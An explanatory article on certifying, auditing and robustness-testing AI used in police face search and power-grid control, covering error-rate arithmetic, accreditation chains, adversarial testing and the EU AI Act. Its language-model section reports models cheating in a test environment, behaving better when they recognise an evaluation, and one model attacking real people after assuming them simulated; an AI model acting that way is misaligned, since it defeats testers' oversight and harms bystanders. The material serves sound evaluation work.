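# Government certification and audit of AI systems in policing and critical infrastructure

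## What certifying, auditing and testing an AI system mean

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Governments have long used it for electrical goods, radio transmitters and meat, and now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially where a wrong output can deprive someone of their liberty or cut off a public service. Police forces use AI to search photographs and watch crowds, while operators of power, water and transport networks use it to forecast demand and detect faults. The rules differ considerably between countries, but they use the same instruments: tests, audits, certificates, impact assessments and permissions to operate. Vendors and officials often use these terms loosely. When a vendor calls its system "certified", a laboratory may have measured the system's errors, or an auditor may only have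 found that the vendor keeps good records.

### Two systems and the ways they fail

In a police face search, an investigator might start with a still of a suspect from a shop camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for every photograph in a police database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds a set value, called the match threshold, the system reports a possible match. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides what to do.

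A false positive is a reported match with the wrong person. Police may then question or arrest somebody who was never near the crime scene. A false negative occurs when the suspect's photograph is in the database but the system does not return it. Officers lose a lead and may wrongly conclude that the suspect has no police record.

The second system is an assistant in the control room of a power grid. It forecasts load (the total demand for electricity) over the coming hours and recommends switching actions (opening or closing circuit breakers to send power along different lines). A human operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the forecast is too low, the operator may have too little generation ready. A bad switching recommendation can push more current through a line than it can carry. Protective equipment then disconnects the line, the current shifts to neighbouring lines,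 and those may disconnect in turn until a region loses power. Operators guard against this by running the network so that it could lose any single line without overloading the rest. A recommendation can use up that margin even when it looks harmless to the operator. The assistant can also fail to recommend action when the grid needs it, or raise so many needless alarms that operators stop reading them.

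An error by the face search affects one person, who may never learn that software picked them out, whereas the grid assistant can, in rare cases, make an error that affects a whole city at once. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the grid system. A forecast that is off by 2% on average over a typical year could be off by 15% on the one freezing evening when there is no spare generation.

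### Error rates and the match threshold

For the face search, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, and repeats them at three thresholds. The figures here are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Match threshold | Missed, of 1,000 people in the database | Wrongly matched, of 1,000 people not in it |
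|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 3 |

The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. It falls from 10% in the top row to 0.3% in the bottom row. The false negative rate, the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them, rises from 2% to 12%. The software is the same in every row, so an accuracy figure means very little without its threshold. A police force that buys a system tested at a threshold of 0.80 and runs it at 0.60 will get different error rates from those in the test.

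The chance of a false match also rises with the size of the database. If *f* is the chance that a single comparison between two different people exceeds the threshold, *N* is the number of photographs, and the comparisons are independent, then the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. When *f* is one in a million, that chance is about 10% for 100,000 photographs and 63% for a million. A test on a small database therefore understates how often the system will produce false matches on a larger one.

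The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people the police search for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.70 in the table, 1,000 searches give about 475 correct matches and 10 false ones if half the people are in the database. If only ten of the 1,000 are in it, the same error rates give nine or ten correct matches and about 20 false ones, so about two matches in three are wrong. Laboratories have measured such error rates for real police systems, and anyone who reads their results needs to know the threshold, the database and the mix of people used in the tests.

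### Measuring, examining, attesting, forecasting, permitting

The table shows the results of a test. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, published in its European edition by Slovenia's standards institute SIST (2020), defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a set procedure. Testing produces numbers, such as 20 false matches in 1,000. Deciding whether that rate is acceptable is a separate step, and someone has to write down the requirement first.

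The requirement can also leave out something important. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, a pass is no evidence about the heating element. Similarly, testing a face search only on well-lit portraits provides little evidence of how it will perform when an officer gives it a blurred still.

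An audit compares evidence with criteria that the parties set beforehand. An auditor of the face search might ask which threshold the force chose, who may run a search, and whether the logs show that an officer reviewed each match. For the grid assistant, the auditor might ask whether the operator tested it again after a new power line came into service. None of these questions requires a new measurement. If the criteria cover only procedure, a system that performs badly can still pass the audit.

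A certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. Before the body issues it, someone tests or audits the system or organisation, someone reviews the evidence, and someone decides whether the requirements are met. Every certificate has a scope, which may be one version of a product or one department of a company. According to SIST's text, a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

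In an impact assessment, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) sets out whom the system may harm and how it will prevent that harm, usually before the first use. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, offers a method for assessing a single AI system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that the standard is guidance for internal use and that no organisation can obtain a certificate against it. The assessment is therefore the deployer's own forecast, and its accuracy depends on the data behind it. A police force that wants to estimate how many innocent people its face search will flag each year needs the false positive identification rate at its own threshold and on a database of its own size, but vendors' brochures seldom give the rate for either.

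A permission to operate is a decision by an authority with the legal power to refuse it. The authority may refuse a system that passed every test, because the law does not allow that use or because the police have not shown that they need it. It may also attach conditions, such as an end date. Sometimes the law makes a certificate a condition of permission. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certification of radio transmitters and leaves the certifying to private bodies that it has approved. Where no law requires a certificate, it only gives buyers information, which they can ignore.

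### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

Standard terminology distinguishes three kinds of assessment by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, a provider assesses what it supplies, or a person or organization assesses itself. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when a police force tries out a vendor's face search before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Only third-party assessment can lead to certification, while a maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration.

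Under SIST's text, a consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, so an external auditor is not necessarily independent. The text also includes regulators who enforce laws that protect the public among its examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests.

Self-assessment can be a reasonable choice because the maker knows the system best and has all the data. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little damage, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can take bad products off the market. Neither example system meets the first condition. The other two depend on the country and on whether its authorities can find out that something went wrong. For example, they may not realize that a software error led to a wrongful arrest.

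Clients normally pay the independent bodies that certify them, which creates a conflict of interest. The usual safeguard is accreditation, which is official confirmation that a testing or certification body is competent to do its work. Separate international standards govern laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and certifiers of management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1). Under Regulation 765/2008, each EU member state has a single national accreditation body. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

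Governments often add their own designation. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories only if they follow the international standards and OSHA's supplementary policies, and it audits them afterwards. The FCC requires the certifiers it approves to check products again after certification and to report to it every year. Bodies that EU member states designate for such work under EU law are called notified bodies.

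The chain of oversight ends with the accreditation bodies. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that applies to them, ISO/IEC 17011, and staff from similar bodies may evaluate them in peer assessments. This arrangement has worked tolerably for toasters, where the tests are old and faults tend to show, but most of the chain is new for AI.

### Certifying the organisation instead of the product

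Organisations get the best-known AI certificate by meeting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation must assess its AI risks, assess the impact of systems that could seriously affect people, act on the results and keep improving. Certification is voluntary. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains, and the standard leaves law, contract or context to define which risks are unacceptable.

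Two vendors of face search could both hold a management-system certificate even if one system misses 2% of the people it should find and the other misses 12%. This is possible because the auditor checks that each vendor has a process for evaluating accuracy and follows it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023) likewise forbids clients to put its management-system marks on a product or to use them in any way that suggests the product conforms.

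The gap is even wider for infrastructure. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that acts on physical equipment, notes that the standard prescribes no architecture and sets no technical security level for components. The same audit finding can therefore reflect quite different weaknesses. If an auditor of the grid assistant's operator writes "monitoring inadequate", the cause might be a bad sensor feed, an outdated forecasting model or a screen that hides warnings, each of which poses a different danger and needs a different repair.

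Assessing the system itself requires different criteria. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the management standard with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers a system's technical and operational properties under six headings, including fairness, reliability, and safety and security.

The organisational certificate still has some value. A product test covers one version on one date, and vendors often update AI software. An organisation that logs failures and reassesses after each update is more likely to notice when accuracy slips. The certificate is reasonable evidence that such routines exist, but a buyer also needs test results for the product.

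Certification also depends on the quality of its auditors, for whom ISO published a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds requirements to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, including rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and how long an audit must take. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the conflict-of-interest clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Under that clause, certifiers may not sell their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Otherwise a firm could design a client's system and then certify its own work.

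Accreditation followed within months. In September 2025 UKAS was observing certifiers' audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to completing accreditation, and twelve more were at an earlier stage. BSI, a British certifier that also holds accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, was the first to finish, in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). The whole chain for this certificate now exists, but it is very new.

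### What stands in an assessor's way

Assessing AI is already a business in Britain. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of the market. Because the roadmap is meant to help the industry grow, the problems it reports in the industry today carry some weight.

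The department admits in its roadmap that buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad. When the roadmap appeared, existing certifications for AI assurance lacked UKAS accreditation, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, sets out the three remedies the department considered: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. All three are hampered by a shortage of standards for assessing AI. Existing standards are narrow, and one written today may be out of date before many firms have qualified under it. Certifying processes is also expensive, and the cost and delay of a comparable scheme in cyber-security put many firms off. The government thought it might be too early for a regulated profession and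 chose to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

Few people have the skills to assess these systems because the work spans several professions. An assessor of the face search has to understand machine learning, statistics, data protection law and police powers; an assessor of the grid assistant has to understand power engineering instead of police powers. The trade association techUK, in *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), reports research by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which found that firms have to train auditors in-house because practical courses are lacking. That has begun to change. In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB (2026), a certifier of individuals, for its schemes for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. Those schemes cover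 management systems, so they do little to help a police force find someone who can measure a false positive rate.

Access to information may be the hardest obstacle, because the organisation being assessed controls it. Companies withhold details to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know what an assessor needs and fear that oversharing will expose their systems to attack. The roadmap lists what an assessor may need, including the system's intended limits, inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for human oversight and the records of changes. Some services require full access to the system's inner workings, while others require only a few documents. The government's possible remedies include secure environments where assessors can examine a system without taking anything away, transparency standards, and official guidelines on sharing information. A year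 after the roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*, a consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, was still mapping what access assessors need.

Assessors of the two example systems face other obstacles besides trade secrets. A police force may refuse to release the photographs needed for a realistic test because they show real suspects and victims, and a grid operator has good reason to keep its network plans from outsiders. Without this material, an assessor can still read the policies and interview the staff, but cannot work out how often the face search will name the wrong person or whether a recommended switch would overload a line.

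## How robustness and security tests are carried out

If a grid operator gives an assessor its network plans, several years of records and a working copy of its control-room assistant, the assessor can measure the assistant's robustness, meaning how well it performs when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately manipulated. The EU AI Act makes accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity legal duties, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists checks that an assessor could make on systems under the Act. The list includes both tests and controls, such as written procedures and backup equipment.

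### Intended use and pass marks

The assessor and the operator first write down what the assistant is for and the conditions in which it has to work. Its purpose might be to forecast load in one region up to 24 hours ahead and recommend switching actions to a trained person who can refuse them. The conditions might include air temperatures between −15 and 38 °C, at least 95% of sensors reporting, and no more than two lines out of service. Outside those limits, the assistant should warn the operator and stop making recommendations, and the assessor also tests whether it does. Buscemi and colleagues include a similar check for a mechanism that transfers control to a human when the system fails.

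Testers then choose metrics, which for the electricity demand forecast should include the largest under-forecast as well as the average error. If demand peaks at 30,000 megawatts and the operator keeps 1,500 megawatts of generation in reserve, a 5% under-forecast at the peak uses up the whole reserve. A sensible pass mark for the largest under-forecast is therefore 5%.

The assessor counts the switching recommendations that would leave the network unable to survive the loss of one line. A standard power-flow program, which calculates the current in every line, can check each recommendation. The assessor might also count needless alarms per shift. If the assistant gives a range with each forecast, the assessor needs to test the ranges too. A range with a stated 90% confidence should contain the actual load about nine times in ten.

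The parties should agree on the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a vendor whose system misses one by 6% will argue that the shortfall is acceptable.

### From ordinary days to a record heatwave

The assessor first runs the system on held-out data, which are records that the developer did not use for training. For a forecasting system, the held-out records must all be later than the training records. If the developer sets aside random hours, the test will include 3 p.m. on days when the model was trained on the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. records, and the measured error will be much too low. It is better to train on records up to the end of 2023 and test on records from 2024 and 2025.

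Next, the assessor degrades the inputs. The assessor adds random errors to the readings to imitate noise, beginning at the sensors' rated accuracy and then going well beyond it. The assessor then imitates missing data by withholding data from single sensors, then a whole substation, then the weather feed. Frozen readings need a separate test, because a sensor that keeps repeating its last plausible value is harder to notice than one that stops reporting. Buscemi and colleagues recommend injecting such faults in a setting that resembles real operation. For a power grid, that means a simulator or a copy of the control room's systems.

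An unprecedented heatwave is harder to test for because no data from one exists. The developer can retrain the model without the hottest days on record, and the assessor can then test it on those days. This shows how that type of model performs in unfamiliar heat, although the retrained model differs from the one the operator will use. Alternatively, engineers can simulate a day three degrees hotter than any on record. They then have to estimate the correct output themselves, including how much further demand can rise when nearly every air conditioner is already running. They also have to allow for the lower current that overhead lines can safely carry in hot weather, since a switching action that was harmless in spring may overload a line in August.

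The table shows example results with invented figures. The pass marks are 3% for average error, 5% for the largest under-forecast and zero unsafe recommendations.

| Test condition | Average error | Largest under-forecast | Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out years | 1.8% | 4.6% | 0 |
| Sensor noise at twice the rated level | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0 |
| One substation's readings missing | 2.6% | 6.2% | 3 |
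| Hottest days, absent from training | 4.9% | 11.0% | 8 |

When a substation's data is missing, the assistant still passes on average error but fails the other two measures. The operator could accept it under narrower operating conditions, so that it makes no recommendations when a substation stops reporting or the forecast temperature approaches the record. The operator would also have to keep measuring the error after installation, because electric cars and heat pumps gradually shift demand away from the pattern the model learned.

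### Disturbances chosen by an adversary

Random noise is a fairly mild test, because random errors in hundreds of readings largely cancel out. An attacker would choose errors that all push the forecast the same way. The assessor therefore wants to know the worst-case error:

max L(f(x + d), y), over all disturbances d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the set of readings, *f* is the assistant and *y* is the right answer. The loss *L* measures how bad an output is, for example by the size of the under-forecast. The largest disturbance the assessor allows is ε, which should reflect what an attacker could do. For example, someone who controls ten meters can change the readings from only those ten, but by a large amount.

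Physics limits how an attacker can alter readings across a power network, because the readings have to be consistent with each other. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes a similar constraint in computer security, where methods borrowed from image recognition tend to produce inputs that could not occur in practice. A tester who ignores such constraints will report attacks that nobody could carry out.

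Nobody can try every *d*, so the assessor has to search for bad ones or prove a limit on the error they can cause. If a search finds a disturbance that causes an under-forecast of 8%, the worst case is at least 8%. A proof might show that no allowed disturbance can cause more than 14%. The worst case is then between 8% and 14%, so if the pass mark is 10%, the assessor does not know whether the assistant passes.

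A test that finds no successful attack is weak evidence that a system is robust. It shows only that one specific attack failed (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Published defences have a poor record. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and others later circumvented 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. An assessor therefore needs to know how the system's defences work and attack them specifically. Keeping the design secret gives limited protection, since attackers can often build a substitute model, practise on it and then use the same attack on the real system.

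An exact proof would show whether a model is robust, but such proofs are difficult for large models. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates. In 2025, NIST's taxonomy still listed scale, the computation required and the range of supported calculations as limits of formal verification.

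### What randomised smoothing proves

Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit by changing the system. It applies to classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed set, so it suits the assistant's choice between switching actions better than its load forecast. The operator runs the model many times on the same readings, adding different random noise each time, and takes the most frequent answer. If one answer is clearly the most frequent even when the noise is large, a small deliberate change to the readings cannot change the result.

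Cohen and colleagues proved how small the change has to be. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most frequent answer, *pB* the probability of the runner-up, and *F* the standard normal distribution function. The answer stays the same for every disturbance smaller than

R = (s/2)(F⁻¹(pA) − F⁻¹(pB))

The size of a disturbance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. If engineers have scaled every reading so that one unit is its usual standard deviation, an attacker cannot change the recommendation by shifting a single reading by less than 0.64 standard deviations, or by shifting 100 readings by less than 0.064 each.

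The proof uses the least favourable model that fits the known probabilities. With two possible answers, that model separates them by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. After a shift of length *D*, the original answer has probability F(F⁻¹(pA) − D/s). This exceeds one half as long as *D* is less than s·F⁻¹(pA), and when *pB* = 1 − *pA*, this limit equals *R*. The proof holds whatever the model's inner workings. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from those probabilities alone.

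For a neural network, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a procedure that uses 100,000 noisy copies of each input and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. It uses a cautious lower estimate of *pA* and abstains unless that estimate exceeds one half. If 90% of the 100,000 copies give the same answer, the radius in the example shrinks only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 100 copies and the same percentage, it would shrink to 0.38.

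Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers was right on about 67% of undisturbed images and provably right on 49% for disturbances up to 0.5. For disturbances up to 3.0, the best result was 12%, from a classifier that was right on 44% of undisturbed images.

Even a valid proof doesn't cover most of what can go wrong in a control room. It shows that the answer stays the same for all nearby readings, so if the assistant recommends the wrong switch for one set of readings, it will recommend the same wrong switch for the others. Each proof covers only small changes to one set of readings. If a breaker's position enters the model as 0 or 1, a single false report changes the input by 1, which is outside the radius of 0.64. A heatwave changes hundreds of readings at once. An attacker who has a stolen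 password or has corrupted the training data may not need to change the readings at all.

### How many clean trials are enough

To estimate how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use, the assessor has to count failures over many trials, because neither a successful attack nor a proof measures that rate. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

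An assistant that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes takes about ten months to make 30,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would still fail three or four times a year.

The trials in a control room are also far from independent. The recommendations at 6 p.m. and 6.15 p.m. rest on almost the same readings, and ten months may contain only one or two difficult evenings. If the records include 40 independent heatwave days and the assistant handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate per heatwave day is about 7%, and thousands of mild days do not lower it. A simulator can supply as many hot days as the assessor wants, but the bound then applies only to simulated days. Developers also cannot count trials they used to find and fix faults as evidence that the repaired system works.

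### A security audit in order

Testers begin a robustness test by disturbing an input to the system. Security auditors also examine how an attacker could reach the inputs, the model or the operator's screen, and whether the protections work.

They begin with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what the attackers want, and what they know and can reach. A grid operator might consider a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group that wants a ransom, and an angry former engineer with a working login. NIST's taxonomy provides the vocabulary for attacks on the AI itself. It sorts them by the attacker's aim, such as making the system unavailable, corrupting its outputs or extracting private data, and by the stage at which they occur. The main classes, with possible effects on the grid assistant, are:

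| Attack class | What the attacker does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters the inputs of a finished model | A badly wrong forecast on one evening |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model, sometimes with a hidden trigger | Errors that appear months later |
| Privacy attack | Uses the model's outputs to recover training data or copy the model | Outsiders learn confidential details of the network |
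| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a component before the operator receives it | A hidden flaw arrives with a purchase |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into text that a language model reads | A recommendation that serves the attacker |

The auditors then trace the training data and the suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could corrupt systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from daily operation, so an attacker can feed in false signals during retraining and teach the detector to treat them as normal. An assistant that learns from each month's grid data has the same weakness. Models bought from suppliers are also hard to check. An auditor can often find a flaw in open-source code by reading it, but may not be able to find one in a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Some theoretical work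 describes flaws that no test could detect. The auditors therefore have to rely partly on the supplier's records and on digital signatures that show whether anyone has altered the files.

The auditors next list everyone who can change the model, its settings or its data feeds, including the vendor's maintenance staff. They also check whether the assistant's computer has any connection to the switching equipment. If the assistant is only supposed to advise, a stolen assistant account should not allow anyone to open a breaker.

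In a penetration test, hired testers try to break in under agreed rules, preferably on a copy of the system. They should start with crude methods. The NIST taxonomy cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found that attackers had manipulated 100 of them, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image rather than by mathematical optimisation.

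The auditors also examine the logs. Buscemi and colleagues call for records that reveal tampering. For the assistant, these should include the model version, the readings, the recommendation and the operator's response. To test the logs, the auditors can have the operator's staff reconstruct the penetration test from them alone.

After the repairs, the testers repeat their attacks. They should also repeat the robustness tests, because a security repair can make the system less accurate. Training a model on manipulated examples, for instance, makes it harder to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on clean data. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also add weaknesses, so the testers need the exact version the operator will install.

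### Standards for these tests

On 14 January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI announced EN 304 223, a security standard for AI (ETSI, 2026). ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) sets out the standard's 13 principles, which cover a system from design to disposal and include evaluating threats, securing the supply chain, testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour. A companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess a system against them. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard began as a technical specification and became a full European Standard after consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 countries. ETSI has also mapped it to the AI Act and to NIST's Cyber AI Profile.

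An auditor can use the 13 principles as a checklist, but a 16-page standard for every kind of AI system can hardly specify how much forecast error a grid operator may tolerate.

ISO and IEC have published narrower documents on measurement. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include mathematical proofs. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers measuring classifier performance. These documents help an assessor choose a method and report the results in a comparable form. The operator, its regulator or the law must still set the pass marks.

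### When the assistant rests on a language model

Everything so far assumes a model with a fixed list of numerical inputs. A vendor might instead build the assistant on a general-purpose language model, so that operators can type questions and the assistant can read maintenance reports and weather bulletins. The worst-case error then no longer has a precise definition, because the amount of text changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the word "not" to a report reverses its meaning, but the whole report may be rewritten without changing what it means.

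Testers have to write such variants themselves, along with spelling mistakes, contradictory reports and documents that contain planted instructions. They also need to run each one several times, since a language model can answer the same question differently. Tests can never cover everything, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still recommend testing, because it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

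Version updates can also make test results out of date. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may replace it without changing its name or connection, and the operator's results then describe a model that is no longer in use. The operator can insist on a fixed version and on notice of changes, and rerun its tests after each update. Differences between versions can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two successive versions of Claude Fable, a model from the US company Anthropic, in an environment that tempted them to cheat. The older version cheated in 57% of runs and the newer one in 34%.

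In the same experiment, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The newer version's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older version's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 trials without a failure do not establish an upper limit on its failure rate in the control room.

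Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls it a key issue in testing whether models behave as intended, because a model that notices a test may behave differently.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without acting on that awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal activity linking the awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor would need this estimate to correct a test result.

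Choosing a model from another country would not do much to avoid evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who were not involved in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would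 harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is sound advice for a grid operator, because a model that made the same mistake in a working control room could cause a blackout.

Assessors can make their tests harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that does this by simulating realistic working environments. A grid operator could go further and run the assistant alongside its staff on live data for several months, recording its recommendations without acting on them. Assessors can also run the same test with and without an obvious cue, as peralice did, and report the difference.

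As a further safeguard, operators can monitor the system after installation, often with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. However, tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The operator therefore also needs checks that do not depend on how the model reasons. A conventional power-flow program can test every recommendation before the operator sees it, though it will not detect when the assistant fails to make a recommendation it should have made.

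## The EU AI Act's assessment of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them, but largely lets the providers choose the tests. Providers must also meet a set of requirements and complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk system or put it into service. The Act bans a few other uses of AI and places few or no duties on most of the rest. It has been in force since August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the first providers now have until December 2027 to comply.

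### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6(1) sets out one way an AI system can be classed as high-risk, which has two conditions. First, the system must be a product covered by the EU's product-safety laws, such as medical software, or a safety component of one, such as a system that stops a lift when it detects a fault. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the second condition across these laws. It found that if a manufacturer may assess a product itself, the AI inside is generally not classed as high-risk, even when it performs a safety function.

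The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The police face search falls under biometrics, as a "remote biometric identification" system. The law enforcement heading covers other police tools, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. The critical infrastructure heading covers only safety components, for example in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

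Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. This exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, and preparatory work. A police tool that turns recorded interviews into searchable text might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks suspects would not qualify.

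The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Since the 2026 amendment, the database entry no longer includes a summary of that reasoning, so outsiders can see which condition the provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, states in its preamble that the old definition risked covering too many systems. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation do not count. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending text, includes an important exception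 in the new Article 6(1b). If a system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever the provider calls it.

The EU removed machinery from the product route and grouped it with cars and aircraft. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to these products, and sector laws have to supply their own.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Every high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits these articles into 87 requirements and sorts them by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or require a document.

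| Article | Main duty of the provider | Requirements | Aimed at AI-specific risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | 19 | 11 |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | Explain the system's abilities and limits to the deployer | 16 | 2 |
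| 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 |

Of the 87 requirements, 27 (31%) address AI-specific risks, 40 prescribe processes and 20 call for documents. The four people who sorted the requirements all work in AI engineering at the same institution, and they agreed least about which ones concern AI-specific risks. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Article 9 requires providers to identify the foreseeable risks of their own systems, and the rest of the text names only some of those risks. It does not explicitly mention distribution shift, a change in conditions after training, which made the grid assistant in the earlier example fail on the hottest days.

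### Article 15 and its missing pass mark

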